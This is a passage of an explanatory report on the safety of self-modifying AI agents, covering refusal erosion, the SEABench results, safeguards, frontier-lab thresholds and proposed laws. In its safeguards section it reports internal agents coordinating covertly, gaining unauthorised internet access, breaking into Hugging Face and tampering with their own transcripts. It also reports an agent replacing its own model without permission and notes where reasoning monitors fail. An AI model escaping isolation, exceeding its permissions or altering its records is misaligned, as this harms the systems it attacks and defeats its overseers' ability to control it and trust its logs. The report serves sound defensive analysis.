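Later studies found the same general pattern. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked Qwen, Gemma and Llama models through 500 steps of self-evolution. At first the models refused 96–99% of harmful requests. That rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and ended at around 70–75%. The paper predicts that longer runs will do more damage, but it also says the refusal rates had stabilised by the end, which suggests that longer runs might not lower them further.

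*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that store notes from past tasks and retrieve the relevant ones for each new task. The notes came only from harmless tasks, and the models' weights never changed. The researchers tested seven models on three safety benchmarks. In all 21 comparisons, the agents carried out more harmful requests after they had accumulated notes, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

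Longer prompts can also make a model behave worse, so the team ran a control with the notes replaced by extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how many harmful requests the agents carried out on BrowserART, a safety benchmark for agents that use a web browser.

| Model | No notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
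| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the notes must have been responsible. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the notes explain how to finish tasks but never when to decline them. When the researchers also stored examples of refusals, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but started to refuse harmless ones.

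### A benchmark that searches for failures

The largest effect comes from *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), a test designed to find failures. Its simulated personal assistant has access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first does ordinary tasks and can update its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then switch off the updates and give it new tasks that it could complete safely or unsafely.

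Assistants that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while matching assistants that had never changed failed none. The updates also raised the share of test tasks that the assistants completed from 35.7% to 47.2%.

The zero is partly due to how the team chose the tests. It started with tests that the unchanged assistant passed, then revised them up to five times, looking for versions that only the updated assistant would fail. The 43.9% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often such assistants fail in ordinary use. Across all the versions the team tried, the updated assistants failed 32% of the time and the unchanged ones 24%. That eight-point gap is a better guide, though the search for failures affects it too.

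Updates to tools led to failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only if asked to, when it should have removed them by default. The failure rate also depended a good deal on the model. It was 30% for GPT 5.6 Luna, the newest of the three models, and 61% for Kimi K2.5.

These experiments used deliberately harmful requests or situations chosen to be difficult. Their results are a strong reason to test an agent's safety again after it changes, but an organisation can't use them to predict how much less safe its own agents will become.

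### What each safeguard catches and misses

Isolation limits the damage a new version can do while people test it. A sandbox can stop an agent from filling a disk or launching endless copies of itself on a shared machine. It doesn't protect against faults that appear only when the agent has real users, and the isolation itself can fail. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

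A fixed evaluator outside the agent's reach prevents the agent from making its own tests easier. But it catches only the problems it tests for, so it should test safety as well as ability. A simple comparison of refusal rates before and after the workflow redesign would have exposed the fall from 36.3% to 5.6%. Some of the safety tests should play no part in choosing versions. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that tainted tests can themselves leave faults that persist in later versions.

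Records of every version help people find the cause of a fault. If version 0 was sound and version 80 is faulty, an engineer can test version 40 to see which half of the series contains the bad change, then keep halving. This takes at most seven tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. Das and colleagues could attribute failures only to an assistant's updates as a whole. They point out that attributing a failure to one update would require comparison with an agent that differed only in that update, and good records make such an agent easy to build.

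Records don't prevent harm, and they are useful only if the agent can't alter them. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Records also explain little about edits to weights.

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, can end a fault quickly, but someone has to notice the fault first, since an automatic check like the one in MOSS detects only a version that stops responding. Rollback can't recall an email the agent has already sent or remove private information from a recipient's computer. It may also undo useful work. If the bad change was number 30 and nobody noticed until number 80, restoring version 29 also removes the 50 later changes, unless engineers can put them back separately.

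Human review catches changes that look wrong or that serve a purpose nobody wanted. It is less reliable for edits to weights and for changes that look sensible, such as making three attempts and picking the best. Reviewers who face hundreds of requests may also start approving them without much thought.

AI reviewers can read more than human reviewers can, and Ouroboros already uses them to approve its edits. Das and colleagues tested a different AI check, which reads an assistant's reasoning before the assistant acts. It flagged 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool's code. Some companies also hide or encrypt their models' reasoning, so their customers can't use this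 check.

Requiring separate approval for training and for deployment would have stopped the agent in Irregular's experiment from replacing its own model without permission. An organisation could let an agent train a model but store the file of new weights where no service can use it. A person, or a system that the agent doesn't control, would then test the file and install it. Recording a digital fingerprint of the approved file would ensure that the same version went into service.

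Approval wouldn't guarantee that the new model was safe, because the approver could still miss a side effect, such as the model accepting requests it used to refuse. Scaffold edits have no training step, but the same idea applies if the agent can write a new version of its code that only someone else can activate. MOSS works roughly this way. The delay is a real drawback for an agent that changes as often as Hope.

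Most organisations would probably get useful protection for the least effort by keeping the tests, the logs and the power to activate a new version outside the agent's control. People could then concentrate on changes to permissions, tools and weights, where mistakes can do the most damage, and leave routine edits to automated checks.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The large AI companies have set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. The thresholds depend on how capable a model is or how fast AI is improving, so they may not cover an agent that edits only its scaffold.

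Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI, or it expects them to. This must also be twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

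Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year (three times the computing power and three times the efficiency), it would grow 81-fold in a year at twice the rate. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

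*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement, in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, that it had met the threshold. The company based this decision on the overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

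Deciding on the basis of expectations lets Anthropic act sooner than if it relied on benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had recognised a significant past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't assess the decision, because Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts. Zinner notes that the filing gives no details of which models the company has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

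Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if others don't, arguing that a company that paused while others carried on could leave the world less safe.

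At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles. It also plans to examine its models' tendencies systematically and publish reports that outside experts review.

The recommendations for the industry are stricter. Developers should make a strong argument that their models haven't acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By then AI may be doing much of a company's safety analysis, so developers should also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence, much as a single agent could tamper with its own evaluator.

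An agent that only edits its scaffold would count towards the threshold only if it made Anthropic's AI progress much faster. The logging plan would probably cover it either way, at least if it was doing critical development work inside Anthropic, because the logs should record its activity whichever part of itself it changed. But when a customer runs an agent on a Claude model, Anthropic may see the agent's requests to the model but not the program that sends them.

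### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. "Critical" means AI can do all the research itself. One sign would be a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that point OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks.

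*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises these thresholds as too vague. The "Critical" threshold refers to a "superhuman research-scientist", but the framework doesn't explain how such a system would differ from current AI that beats people at narrow tasks, or define the safeguards OpenAI would need at that level. Another criticism is that OpenAI judges its own models. For GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested biological and cyber risks, but none tested self-improvement.

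The lack of outside testing seems the more serious problem. A precise threshold is of limited use if the only judge is a company that would face restrictions for crossing it. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside assessment is possible, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also had two levels. One was for AI that had already made AI progress much faster than in the past. The other was for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

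A scaffold can change what a model can do without changing the model, which complicates all these frameworks. For example, the DGM's best scaffold roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. If a company tests a model with a simple scaffold and finds that it falls below a threshold, a customer's agent could later write a scaffold that takes the model above it. The company would have released nothing new, so it would have no obvious point at which to repeat the test.

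### Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to restrict customers' use of its models to develop frontier language models. It announced in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by Willison (2026), that it would make Claude less effective at helping with such work, including building the systems for a model's initial training, spreading training over many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

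Anthropic planned to alter users' prompts, steer the model's internal activity or use a slightly retrained version, without telling users when it did so. It withdrew the policy after what Willison calls "widespread outrage from the research community".

One objection was to the secrecy. Another, from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, was that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own research. Howard argued that if the company with the leading model wanted to slow down recursive self-improvement, it should stop using that model for AI development and let others have it. Limiting everyone else would have increased Anthropic's lead without slowing Anthropic down.

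The restriction would have had little effect on an agent that rewrote its own prompts and tools, since none of the examples covers that work. If it had affected such an agent, it could have made the agent's changes to itself harder to check. An agent testing a new tool while its model was secretly performing worse might attribute the poor results to the tool and discard a useful change.

### Proposed laws and reporting rules

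Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger controls, but none had become law by early December 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to a November article in *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

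The definitions would determine whether either ban applies to an agent that edits only its scaffold. "AI that builds better AI" could include both the DGM and an assistant that writes itself a more convenient search tool, while a ban limited to new models would exclude both.

The SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. The news site Transformer reported on 4 December that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

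Evaluators inside a company could examine the self-editing agents it runs, and limits on the growth of capabilities could cover gains from better scaffolds if the government measured whole agents and not just models. Liability might also cover harm caused by a customer's agent, but a court would have to decide whether the model's developer was at fault or the customer who let the agent rewrite the program around the model.

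Reporting rules would be easier to apply, since a regulator wouldn't have to decide in advance which changes were dangerous. Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how they decide to use AI systems more widely, how they oversee those systems, and any incidents.

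A self-editing scaffold inside an AI company could fall under such a rule if it contributed to research or caused an incident. But most companies that run agents don't develop frontier models, so neither these reporting rules nor the AI companies' own thresholds would apply to them. An assistant like Hope would have only the checks its operator chose to build.
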